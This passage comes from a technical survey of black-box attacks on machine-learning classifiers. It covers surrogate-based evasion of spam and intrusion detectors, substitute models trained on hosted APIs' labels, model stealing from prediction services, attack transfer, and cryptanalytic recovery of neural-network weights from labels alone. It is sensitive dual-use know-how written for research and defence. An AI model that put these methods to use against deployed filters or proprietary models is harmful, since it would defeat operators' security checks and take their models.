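The two percentages refer to different parts of the feature space. The surrogate's accuracy depends on real connections, normal and malicious, which may occupy a small part of the space. The attacker chooses the attack inputs and can place them where the surrogate is most reliable. Suppose a surrogate accepts only half of the region that the target accepts, and nothing outside it. It makes many mistakes on real data, but every input it accepts also gets past the target. The attacker needs the surrogate to be right about the inputs it accepts, and loses little if it wrongly rejects others.

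Sethi and Kantardzic interpreted the result to mean that partial reverse engineering is enough. A less flattering possibility is that the target accepts most of the feature space, in which case nearly any input would get through, however bad the surrogate is. The Qsar surrogate was right only 42 percent of the time, yet 99 percent of its attack inputs succeeded.

### Other targets

Sethi and Kantardzic replaced the target with four kinds of nonlinear classifier but kept the attacker's surrogate linear. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label of its three closest training examples. A support vector machine with a radial kernel can have a curved boundary. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on a single feature, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees, here 50. The table shows averages over the ten datasets and the worst result for each attack.

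| Target | Anchor points, average | Anchor points, lowest | Reverse engineering, average | Reverse engineering, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.0% | 89% (Digits08) | 92.9% | 78% (Credit) |
| Radial kernel | 93.0% | 48% (Spambase) | 85.5% | 50% (Theorem) |
| Decision tree | 82.8% | 8% (Spambase) | 62.2% | 11% (Spambase) |
| Random forest | 89.5% | 62% (Theorem) | 72.7% | 27% (KDD99) |

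Trees and forests were much harder to copy. A tree cuts the feature space into boxes, and one flat surface can't follow their edges. The anchor points attack also loses its guarantee against them, because a point between two accepted boxes may fall into a rejected one.

On Spambase, the tree relied on a few key features, and both attacks added noise to every feature, whether or not it mattered. For example, if an input passes only when three features are very close to zero, and noise pushes each one too high half the time, only one attack input in eight gets through. Sethi and Kantardzic suggested using less noise, but that would make the attack inputs more alike, and a random forest trained on the same data accepted at least 98 percent of the attack inputs despite the noise. The tree's resistance therefore seems to come from where its boundary happened to lie on this dataset, so it is no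 reason to expect trees to be safe in general.

The last target was Google's Prediction API. Customers uploaded a dataset, and the service trained a model of an undisclosed type and answered queries about new inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic uploaded their three security datasets and attacked the resulting models with the same budget. The anchor points and reverse engineering attacks both had evasion rates of 100 percent on Spambase and KDD99. On CAPTCHA, the anchor points attack reached 99 percent and the reverse engineering attack reached 97 percent. The 1,000 exploratory queries cost only about 50 cents.

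The attackers didn't know what kind of model Google's service used, but they had supplied its training data. The model protected no real product and had no defence against probing. On Spambase, every attack input succeeded even though the surrogate was only 48 percent accurate, which suggests that Google's model accepted a very large part of the feature space. Google shut the service down on April 30, 2018.

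### Why the inputs have to differ

An attacker who only wants a high evasion rate can find one accepted input and send it 2,000 times. The defender can stop this by blocking that input. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore also used three measures of how widely the successful attack inputs were spread.

The standard deviation measures the overall spread, but it can be high even if the inputs form a few tight clusters. The average distance from each input to its five nearest neighbours reveals such clustering. The third measure is the average length of a link in the shortest network that connects all the inputs, which also reflects the distance between clusters. The reverse engineering attack produced more varied inputs by all three measures on every dataset.

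They then simulated a blacklist. The attacker sent 2,000 inputs, the defender stored them, and the attacker used the same knowledge to generate 2,000 more. The blacklist blocked any new input within a distance of 0.1 × √D of a stored one, where D is the number of features. It stopped about 45 percent of the anchor points attack on average, but on eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the reverse engineering attack.

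The distances between attack inputs explain the difference. On Credit, which has 61 features, the blacklist covered inputs within 0.78 of each stored one. The average distance between an attack input and its five nearest neighbours was 1.19 for the anchor points attack and 2.22 for reverse engineering. A defender could widen the blacklist, but that would block more legitimate inputs, and the experiment didn't measure how many. Sethi and Kantardzic presented the experiment as an illustration of why variety matters, not as a finished defence.

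Adding more noise makes anchor point inputs more varied, but fewer get through because the attacker knows nothing about the space between the anchor points and the boundary. In the tests on Credit, Theorem and Spambase, the evasion rate fell quickly as the noise increased. Reverse engineering was a better way to gain variety. An attacker in a hurry might still prefer anchor points, since more than half of the inputs got past even a blacklist built from the previous wave.

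### How much exploration adds to chance

These evasion rates mean little without knowing how often random guesses would have succeeded. Sethi and Kantardzic do not report this, but the seed phase gives a rough estimate. If the target accepts a share p of random points, the expected number of random probes until both labels have appeared is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

On Cancer, the seed phase took 43 probes on average, which fits a target that accepts either about 2 percent or about 98 percent of random points. The target accepted 99 percent of the probes during exploration, even with a radius of almost 0.5, so 98 percent is far more likely. On Spambase, the seed phase took 21 probes, but the target accepted only half of the probes during exploration, so the estimate is that it accepts about 5 percent of random points.

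| Dataset | Average probes in seed phase | Estimated share of random points accepted | Share of exploratory probes accepted | Evasion, anchor points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qsar | 49.5 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Cancer | 42.9 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Sonar | 24.0 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| CAPTCHA | 7.3 | 86% | 92% | 99% |
| KDD99 | 6.1 | 83% | 91% | 99% |
| Diabetes | 2.9 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Spambase | 20.6 | 5% | 50% | 93% |

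The estimates assume that the seed phase ended as soon as both labels had appeared. For the other three datasets, the counts don't show whether the target accepted more or less than half of the space.

On Qsar, Cancer and Sonar, exploration added almost nothing. An attacker could have skipped it and sent random points, which would also have been varied enough to avoid the blacklist. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.26 to 0.27 for the reverse engineering attack. The surrogate's 93 percent success rate on KDD99 also looks less impressive given that random points would have got through about 83 percent of the time.

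Spambase is much better evidence that probing works. The evasion rate rose from about 5 percent to 93 percent with anchor points and 71 percent with reverse engineering, so the attacker must have learned something useful from the 1,000 probes. On Diabetes, the rate rose from 50 to 98 percent, but the careful search was no better than random probing at finding accepted points. The gain came from mixing pairs of accepted points, which worked so well because the target's accepted region was convex.

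The size of the accepted region is partly the defender's choice. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* with binary features and two training examples, a legitimate one with every feature at 1 and a malicious one with every feature at 0. A classifier could accept an input if any feature is 1, if one chosen feature is 1, or only if all of them are. All three rules classify both examples correctly. With ten features, a random input has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of passing the "any" rule, a 1 in 2 chance of passing the "one chosen" rule, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the "all" rule.

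Sethi and colleagues also tested a one-class classifier, which draws a tight boundary around legitimate examples and rejects everything else. On artificial data with ten features, it cut the evasion rate of the anchor points attack from 99 to 4 percent. With two features, the rate fell only from 89 to 56 percent, and on CAPTCHA from 99 to 88. However, they could not train a one-class classifier that was accurate enough to use on their phishing and handwriting datasets. Any attack input that gets past a tight boundary also looks very much like legitimate data, so the defender will struggle to detect it or retrain the classifier to reject it.

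### Numbers without an email behind them

The attack inputs in all these experiments are lists of numbers. A Spambase input specifies how often certain words appear, among other things, but nobody wrote an email with those frequencies or checked that it would still work as spam. A random point also has no true label. The evasion rate counts every accepted attack input as a success, on the assumption that each one is malicious.

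Many of the lists may not correspond to any possible object. Sethi and Kantardzic converted categories into yes-or-no features with values of 0 and 1, but their published algorithms add noise and mix points without rounding the results. An input could end up with 0.4 for one of these features and 0.7 for another. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) treats such inputs as invalid, along with any that have two values for the same category or none. A service that checks its inputs could reject them before they reach the classifier.

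Rules that connect several features are harder to satisfy. For example, only network connections that use the TCP protocol can have TCP flags. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned rules of this kind from phishing data and from intrusion data derived from KDD99. They found that up to 82 percent of the adversarial examples made by leading white-box methods broke the rules, even though these methods use full knowledge of the model. When the researchers adjusted the examples to obey the rules, the model's accuracy under attack improved by as much as 34 percent.

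Nobody has measured how many of Sethi and Kantardzic's inputs would pass such a check, but they add noise without accounting for how features depend on one another. This problem is common in research on tabular data (data in rows and columns). The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* warns that ignoring feasibility often produces unrealistic examples, and Silva and colleagues found that evaluations still count invalid examples as successes. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) builds realistic constraints into a label-only attack from the start. An input that obeys every rule may still be harmless, since a row of KDD99 can describe a possible connection that does no damage.

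## Substitute models trained from a hosted classifier's answers

An image classifier accepts any grid of pixel values, so someone probing it doesn't have to make sure that each input could come from a real object. Its boundary is much harder to copy than a linear spam filter's, though, because it is curved and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 features. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that labels alone are still enough to train a surrogate, which they called a substitute, and that inputs designed to fool the substitute usually fool the target too.

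### The training loop

Their first target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours they had access to a classifier that was correct about 95 percent of the time and returned only labels. They then acted as an outsider who had no more than 150 images.

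The attacker asks the target to label this small starting set and trains a substitute network on the answers. Because the attacker owns the substitute, they can calculate how its output for an image's label would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. They use these slopes to make a new image from each old one:

new image = old image + 0.1 × sign(slope)

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.6 if brightening it raises the output and to 0.4 if brightening it lowers the output. The attacker sends the new images to the target, adds them and the labels it returns to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats the process. This is meant to focus queries on the directions in which the output changes fastest. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

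Each round doubles the training set, so 100 starting images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues improved on this in two ways. The first reverses the direction of the steps every few rounds, which moves images towards the substitute's boundary instead of away from it. After nine rounds against a network trained locally, this raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78 to 89 percent. The second stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 randomly chosen new images per round, which cuts the total after six rounds to 2,000 queries.

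### Attacks on three hosted services

To attack, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute. A model's loss is a number that rises as the model gets an input more wrong, and its gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each feature. The method moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

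They mostly used ε = 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. People can see the change but can still read the digit.

MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 percent of the altered digits when the substitute's training started from 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72 percent when it started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. Papernot and colleagues reported 6,400 queries, which fits six doublings of the 100 drawn digits, since six doublings of the 150 images would give 9,600.

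The researchers repeated the attack, again using only the labels, on models they had trained with Amazon's and Google's services. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified when the substitute was a neural network and when it was a logistic regression model, a simpler linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
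|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with both improvements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

For comparison, both models misclassified about 8 percent of the unaltered digits. The 800 training queries average 0.08 queries per image over the 10,000 attack images.

### The price of a more faithful copy

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, wanted copies that matched the target on almost every input. Their most efficient attacks used the scores that services returned. Logistic regression turns a linear sum into a probability by a known formula, so the attacker can reverse the formula and solve for the weights. For a digit classifier on Amazon with 64 features and ten classes, this took 10 × 65 = 650 queries and cost seven cents. The copy matched the original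 on every input tested.

Decision trees need a different method. The service BigML returned a score that often identified the branch an input had reached. Tramèr and colleagues could find each test in the tree by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score. They copied two trees exactly, one with 1,150 queries and the other with 4,013. Like Papernot's team, they attacked only models in their own accounts.

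Copying a model took many more queries when the classifier returned only labels. Two-class logistic regression models took 41 queries on average with scores. With labels, the best approach when queries were limited was to train a copy, query the points where its predictions were least certain and retrain, which took 827 queries on average to reach 99 percent agreement. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average to reach about the same level, and choosing points near the copy's boundary hardly helped. Papernot's substitutes were much larger networks trained with a few thousand queries, and they agreed with their targets only about 80 percent of the time, though that was enough for evasion.

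Rounding the scores didn't protect the models much. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the equation-solving attack, and even when the scores were rounded to two, the attack worked far better than one using labels alone.

### Why an attack carries over

Researchers call it transfer when an input designed to fool one model also fools another. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple approximation. If the attacker makes a change of l2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

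ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's gradient, so it measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in its input. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with full access to the target has R = 1. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, R is 0.5, and the attacker must change the input roughly twice as much for the same effect.

When the input has many features, even a substitute that roughly matches the target is useful. Suppose that all 784 pixels of a digit matter equally and the substitute has the right sign for 60 percent of them. An attack then moves 470 pixels the right way and 314 the wrong way, a net gain of 156. Random signs would typically give a net effect of about 28, equally likely to help or hurt the attack.

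Papernot and colleagues found agreement between the gradient signs of substitute models and those of a target. Agreement was highest near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and increased as the substitute trained. Substitutes whose attacks transferred less well also shared fewer signs with the target.

Transfer can be weaker when the two models learn in different ways. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several types of model on MNIST in a companion study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Neural networks trained on separate sets of images misclassified at least 49 percent of the inputs designed to fool one another. A neural network misclassified fewer than half of the inputs designed for any other type of model, but a decision tree misclassified 87 percent of those designed for logistic regression.

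An attack may also fail because it stops too early. An input that barely crosses the substitute's boundary will fool the target only if the target's boundary is in almost the same place. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend moving the input as far past the boundary as the permitted change allows. In one of Papernot's tests, attacks transferred 15 percent of the time when they altered 7 percent of the pixels and 56 percent of the time when they altered 29 percent.

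Defenders can try to reduce S by adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. When Papernot and colleagues did this with changes of 0.15, an attack of size 0.3 succeeded only 10 percent of the time when calculated from the target's own gradient, but 39 percent of the time when calculated on a substitute. The target's gradient no longer reliably showed where its boundary was, but the training had not moved the boundary far enough away, a weakness known as gradient masking. Training with changes of 0.3 was a real defence against attacks of that size, reducing the substitute's success rate to 1.3 percent. Against attacks of size 0.4, the rate was 10 percent.

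### A copy that is 95 percent right

On KDD99, a surrogate that was inaccurate on ordinary data still produced inputs that the target accepted. A surrogate can also be accurate on ordinary data but useless for evasion. Suppose the toy fraud check, which refuses a payment when x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 10, handles 1,000 payments. It accepts 900 everyday payments of up to $400 made within 200 km of home. It refuses the other 100, all made at least 500 km from home, of which 50 are for $200 to $600 and 50 are for more than $600.

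One attacker has a copy that doesn't use distance and rejects any payment above $600. It gives the same answer as the real check on 95 percent of the 1,000 payments. The attacker wants to get an $800 payment at 500 km accepted. The copy would accept the payment if the amount were reduced to $600, but the real check rejects every amount above zero at 500 km, so no reduction will work.

Another attacker's copy has the correct weights but too low a threshold, so it refuses any payment for which x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 6. If 250 of the everyday payments exceed 6, this copy is right only 75 percent of the time. Yet the nearest payment it accepts, $560 at 20 km, also gets past the real check. The change is larger than necessary but in the right direction. Demontis's R is 1 for this copy and 0.45 for the one that ignores distance.

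Tests on ordinary data miss a substitute's errors near the boundary because most of that data lies far from it. When Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers with several classes from labels alone, the copies agreed with their targets more often on real test data than on points drawn evenly from the whole feature space. They concluded that real inputs were on average far from the boundary. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes accuracy, which means giving correct answers, from fidelity, which means giving the target's answers, including its mistakes. More attacks transfer from a copy with high fidelity.

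Accuracy is still relevant to transfer, though. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the two had no strong correlation, after finding that a traffic-sign substitute with 60 percent accuracy transferred as well as two with 71 percent. But in their results for nine digit-recognition substitutes with different designs, the correlation is about 0.88. The three designs without convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, were the least accurate and transferred worst. Accuracy may partly reflect how closely a substitute's design resembles the target's.

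### Training or attacking with the next query

When queries are limited, each one used to improve the surrogate leaves one fewer for attacking the target. In Papernot's method, the attacker decides when to switch from one to the other. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) instead uses an algorithm that chooses between them before each query.

AMEBA treats the choice between training the surrogate and attacking the target as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The "train" option gets the target's label for a new input and retrains the surrogate. It counts as a success if the surrogate's accuracy on the target's labels improves in cross-validation, a test on examples held out from training. The "attack" option looks for an input that the attacker can alter to fool the surrogate, then sends the altered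 version to the target. It counts as a success if the target misclassifies that version.

For each option, AMEBA keeps a count of successes and a count of failures, both starting at 1. Before each query, it draws a random number for each option from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on the two counts, and takes the option with the higher number. This method is called Thompson sampling. If one attack has failed and one training query has succeeded, AMEBA still has a one in six chance of attacking next, because two results are weak evidence. After seven successes in ten attacks and two in ten training queries, it chooses training only about 1.5 percent of the time.

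Calzavara and colleagues tested AMEBA on Spambase and on datasets about wines and RNA sequences, using 1,000 queries, including 100 to train an initial surrogate. The surrogate was always a linear support vector machine. They compared AMEBA with 15 fixed plans that trained the surrogate first and attacked afterwards, each with a different number of training queries. The table shows how many attacks succeeded under AMEBA and under the best fixed plan, which a real attacker couldn't have identified in advance.

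| Dataset and target | Size of change (l2) | Best fixed plan | AMEBA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, random forest | 0.10 | 245 | 395 | 61% |
| Spambase, random forest | 0.15 | 462 | 560 | 21% |
| Spambase, logistic regression | 0.10 | 186 | 326 | 75% |
| Wine, random forest | 0.20 | 230 | 241 | 5% |
| Wine, random forest | 0.25 | 406 | 454 | 12% |
| CodRNA, random forest | 0.10 | 290 | 411 | 42% |
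| CodRNA, random forest | 0.15 | 475 | 560 | 18% |

On four neural networks trained on MNIST, with 3,000 queries, the gain was between 22 and 40 percent.

Better timing explains only part of this. An input that can't fool the surrogate uses no queries, and AMEBA retries it once the surrogate has improved. The fixed plans discard it, so they can run out of inputs with queries left over. When the researchers switched off these retries on Spambase, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed plan against both types of tree ensemble. The fixed plans also had to take their extra training inputs from the 900 set aside for attacks, while AMEBA had a separate supply. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence for reusing inputs as for the bandit algorithm.

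AMEBA also chose its training inputs at random. Calzavara and colleagues left it to future work to combine the algorithm with inputs designed to reveal more about the target, like those in Papernot's loop.

### Transfer and direct queries in recent work

Later research gives reasons to doubt high transfer rates. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that attackers in supposedly black-box tests often have the target's training data or know how many classes it uses, which inflates the results. Papernot's earlier experiments with MetaMind hinted at this, since transfer was lower with drawn digits than with images from the same collection as the target's training data.

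Choosing a good surrogate is also difficult. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that gradient attacks often overfit, exploiting quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Common remedies include smoothing the search and randomly transforming the image at each step. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers of small photographs by how hard they were to fool and found no consistent link between a surrogate's rank and how well its attacks transferred. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks aren't guaranteed to succeed.

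Attackers can make up for an imperfect surrogate by checking its predictions against the target. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes BASES, a method that combines several surrogates and uses the target's answers to adjust each one's weight. Another method, CGAttack, learns a distribution of likely adversarial changes from surrogates. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), CGAttack keeps part of what it learned fixed and updates the rest by querying the target.

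Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, use surrogate models to attack targets that return only labels. Their attack looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest, using binary search to measure the distance. To adjust the direction, it tests the surrogates' gradients alongside some random directions and combines them according to the target's answers. A surrogate gradient that turns out to be unhelpful has little influence on the result.

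A surrogate can save an attacker many queries even when its gradient is only weakly aligned with the true one. In a space of D features, k random directions together capture on average a share k/D of the true gradient's squared length. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one captures 1 percent. For an image with Inception's 268,203 values, an attacker would need about 2,700 random directions to capture the same share. Ma and colleagues report that their method needed significantly fewer queries than 11 leading alternatives on two standard image datasets. The saving depends on a surrogate trained for a similar task, so Jalwana's objection about hidden knowledge is relevant here too.

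## Recovering a whole network from its labels

A substitute can be good enough for evasion even if it is a poor copy. Some researchers have attempted the harder task of recovering the target's own weights from its labels, so that the copy gives the same answer as the target almost everywhere. This is possible for one common family of neural networks because the hidden weights determine where the decision boundary bends.

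### Why the boundary bends

These networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so for any input a unit is either on or off. The units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final class scores are the hidden layers. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

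As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input. The boundary between two classes, where their scores tie, is then flat. When a unit switches on, it starts to contribute to the scores. Its output starts at zero, so the scores don't jump, but they begin to change at a different rate, and the boundary continues from the same place at a new angle. The whole boundary therefore consists of flat pieces joined at bends, and a hidden unit switches at each bend.

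A toy network with two features, x and y, shows how much the bends reveal. It has a hidden unit that outputs max(x, 0), and it computes

s = y − max(x, 0)

The classifier labels an input A if s is below 0, B if s is between 0 and 2, and C if s is above 2. Computing the three scores 0, s and 2s − 2 and picking the highest gives these regions. Where x is negative, the hidden unit is off and s equals y, so the boundaries are the horizontal lines y = 0 and y = 2. Where x is positive, s equals y − x, and both boundaries rise at 45 degrees. The boundaries bend at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the line through these two points is x = 0, where the hidden unit switches.

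An attacker who sees scores can find this line without going near a boundary. Along the path from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), s stays at 1 until x reaches 0 and then starts to fall. An attacker who sees only labels gets B for almost the whole path, with no change at x = 0, so they have to follow the boundary and notice where it turns.

### From bends to weights

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, describe how to collect bends. The attacker picks two random inputs with different labels and uses binary search to find a boundary point between them. After a small step in a random direction, they find a second boundary point nearby, then continue in a straight line through the two. The line stays on the boundary as long as the boundary is flat. In the toy network, an attacker who follows y = 0 from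 the left stays on the boundary until x = 0, where the boundary starts to rise and the line enters region A. After locating the bend, the attacker measures the angle of the flat piece on each side, using about one binary search per feature.

With three features, the flat pieces are parts of planes, and two of them meet along a line, like a crease in folded paper. With D features, a crease has D − 2 dimensions, while the surface on which a first-layer unit switches has D − 1. One crease determines that surface except for its rotation around the crease. A second crease made by the same unit elsewhere determines the rotation. Researchers call these creases intersection spaces or dual spaces, and the points on them intersection points or dual points.

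The attacker doesn't know which unit made which crease, so the next step is to group the creases by unit. Two creases from the same first-layer unit lie in one flat surface, while two unrelated creases almost never do, just as two random lines in a room almost never lie in a common plane. The attacker can test this by calculating how many dimensions the pair spans.

Once two or more creases have fixed a unit's surface, the direction perpendicular to it gives the unit's weights, up to a common factor. In the toy network, the direction perpendicular to the line x = 0 is (1, 0), so the unit depends on x but not on y. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's weights and bias and halving the weights that later units give to its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. The sign does matter, because max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) have the same boundary, x = 0, but the first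 is on where x is positive and the second where x is negative.

In the toy network, the boundary's angle reveals the sign. The boundary is horizontal to the left of x = 0, so x has no influence there and the unit must be off. In a real layer, many other units also respond to x, so neither side looks this simple. Finding the sign held up research for several years.

When the attacker knows the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and treat them as the inputs to a smaller network. The surfaces on which second-layer units switch are bent in the original feature space but flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. The attacker can then repeat the procedure one layer at a time. Deeper layers need more bends, because a unit that is off at a bend contributes nothing there, so the attacker can't learn the weight on its output from that bend. In the experiments by Carlini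 and colleagues, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later ones could need millions.

### From exact scores to labels

Much of this work comes from cryptographers, who noticed that neural networks resemble block ciphers. Both alternate secret linear steps with a publicly known nonlinear step, and in both an attacker can choose inputs to expose the secret. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used exact scores to recover the weights of ReLU networks up to sign. They then had to search through combinations of signs, whose number doubles with each extra unit. Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this search in 2024 and attacked a network with about 1.25 million parameters. According to Carlini and colleagues, these attacks depend on scores with 64-bit precision.

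Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) presented the first attack to use only labels in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They reported that recovering a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on a single processor core. Carlini and colleagues point out that the networks had at most four hidden units, so almost all the parameters must have been weights on tens of thousands of input features. The number of queries was polynomial, meaning that it grew no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, but the computing time was exponential because the attack still tried every combination of signs. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁷⁷ combinations.

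Carlini and colleagues, who presented their attack at the Eurocrypt 2025 conference, replaced this search with a measurement. The attacker starts at a bend and follows the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the target unit is on, its output changes as the attacker moves, which helps push later units towards switching. The next bend should therefore be closer on that side.

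As a rough estimate, suppose that a step changes the target unit's sum by ε and the sum of every other unit in a layer of d units by about ε/√d. The other units together contribute a change of length ε. If the target unit is on, it adds its own change of ε at right angles to theirs, for a total of √(ε² + ε²), or about 1.4ε. In the middle layers of the test network, the actual ratio was about 1.2 rather than 1.4. A single comparison is often wrong when the difference is this small, so the attacker repeats it at many bends and takes a majority vote. If the correct side wins only 55 percent of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99 percent confidence.

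They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network had 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered all 832 signs correctly, and usually recovered the weights to 18 or more binary digits. However, they used several shortcuts unavailable to an outsider. They calculated the boundary's angles from the network's parameters instead of measuring them with queries. They left out the time needed to group the bends, which they expected to take weeks, and when attacking each layer they assumed they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work, but not that someone with only query access could have carried them out in sequence.

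### Units that never switch

The polynomial-time claim also assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (October 2025) that this assumption fails in deep networks because some units are almost always on.

Every input to a fully connected ReLU network has to pass through hidden units, so the term y in the toy network might come from a unit that outputs max(y + 100, 0), with 100 subtracted afterwards. This unit switches on at y = −100, but both boundaries lie at y = 0 or above. The unit is therefore on along their entire length and never bends them, so the attacker has no bend from which to recover its weights.

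Ito and colleagues looked for such units in networks of 20 layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. In each layer they found the unit that was least often on and the one that was least often off when the network received random inputs. Both probabilities shrank exponentially with depth. They also found that the number of bends an attacker discovers for a unit is roughly proportional to

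2p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the unit is on. For a unit that is on half the time, this is 0.5. For one that is off once in a million inputs, it is 0.000002, so bends for that unit are 250,000 times rarer.

An attacker can miss a unit that is always off without affecting the recovery, because the unit passes nothing on. An always-on unit affects every later layer, so an attacker who misses it will get those layers wrong. Ito and colleagues tested this by assuming the attacker had missed one always-on unit in the ninth layer, then recovering the tenth. The error in the recovered weights fell as they used more bends, but levelled off before reaching zero.

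They also proposed a remedy called cross-layer extraction. A unit that never switches only multiplies and adds, so its weights merge with those of the next layer. The attacker can recover the merged weights from bends that the next layer's units cause, then build a copy in which the always-on unit has no switch. In the toy network, this means replacing max(y + 100, 0) − 100 with y. The copy gives the same label everywhere, even below y = −100, where both versions output A. If a layer has several always-on units, the attacker can't separate their weights but can recover combinations of them that work equally well. In a test on networks with 1, 2 and 13 such units in one layer, the recovered combinations were almost exactly right.

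The copy may be wrong wherever one of these units switches. If ten units each leave their usual state on one random input in a million, the copy should be right on at least 99.999 percent of random inputs. An attacker who needs a copy that is correct on every input may still need exponentially many queries, or may never succeed. The objection therefore undermines the polynomial-time claim for exact recovery of deep networks, but it matters less for an attacker who can tolerate rare errors, and it doesn't contradict the result for the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Ito and colleagues stressed that their attack and the earlier one were still theoretical, because both assumed that the attacker could locate bends without numerical error.

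### The first complete recovery of trained networks

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026), the same three researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, carried out the whole attack with labels alone. They recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Carlini and colleagues had by then added a complete attack to their own paper, but they ran it on an artificial network whose hidden-layer weight vectors were at right angles to one another, which made the signs much easier to determine.

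The main advance was a way to settle signs without any extra queries. At a bend, the attacker has already measured the boundary's angle on both sides, recorded as the direction at right angles to each flat piece. If v is this direction on the off side and w is the target unit's weight vector as it appears from the input, the direction on the on side is

v + βw

for some number β. In the toy network, v is (0, 1), w is (1, 0) and β is −1, so the on-side direction is (−1, 1). The cosine of the angle between w and the boundary direction is 0 on the off side and −0.71 on the on side.

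In a real layer, v also depends on the other units' weights, so the off-side cosine varies around zero from bend to bend. The on-side cosine varies more because β adds a positive or negative amount each time. The attacker therefore compares the spread of the cosines on the two sides over many bends. Trained networks complicate this comparison because their weight vectors tend to cluster around a few directions, so Ito and colleagues rescaled the space to make those directions count for less. Under simplifying assumptions, the on-side variance is then three times the off-side variance, and about 45 bends are enough for a clear result.

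In a separate test on a larger MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method used 50 bends per unit and got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five. The earlier method of following the boundary to the next bend got 337 right, even with perfect knowledge of where the bends were, although its inventors had recommended up to 1,000 bends per unit. *Normal Alignment*, another paper from September 2026, also uses the boundary's angles at bends. When combined with an equation-solving step, its method recovers all signs exactly in polynomial time.

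Besides the signs, a complete attack had to deal with false groups of creases. In deeper layers, many groups passed the test for belonging to one unit but came from a later layer or from a single flat piece of the decision boundary. To reject the false groups from later layers, the researchers calculated where the supposed unit would switch in a part of the feature space they hadn't used yet, then checked whether the boundary bent there. When some of a unit's weights were missing, they also had to search for extra bends, and if there were none, use cross-layer extraction.

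| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Total queries | Same label as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
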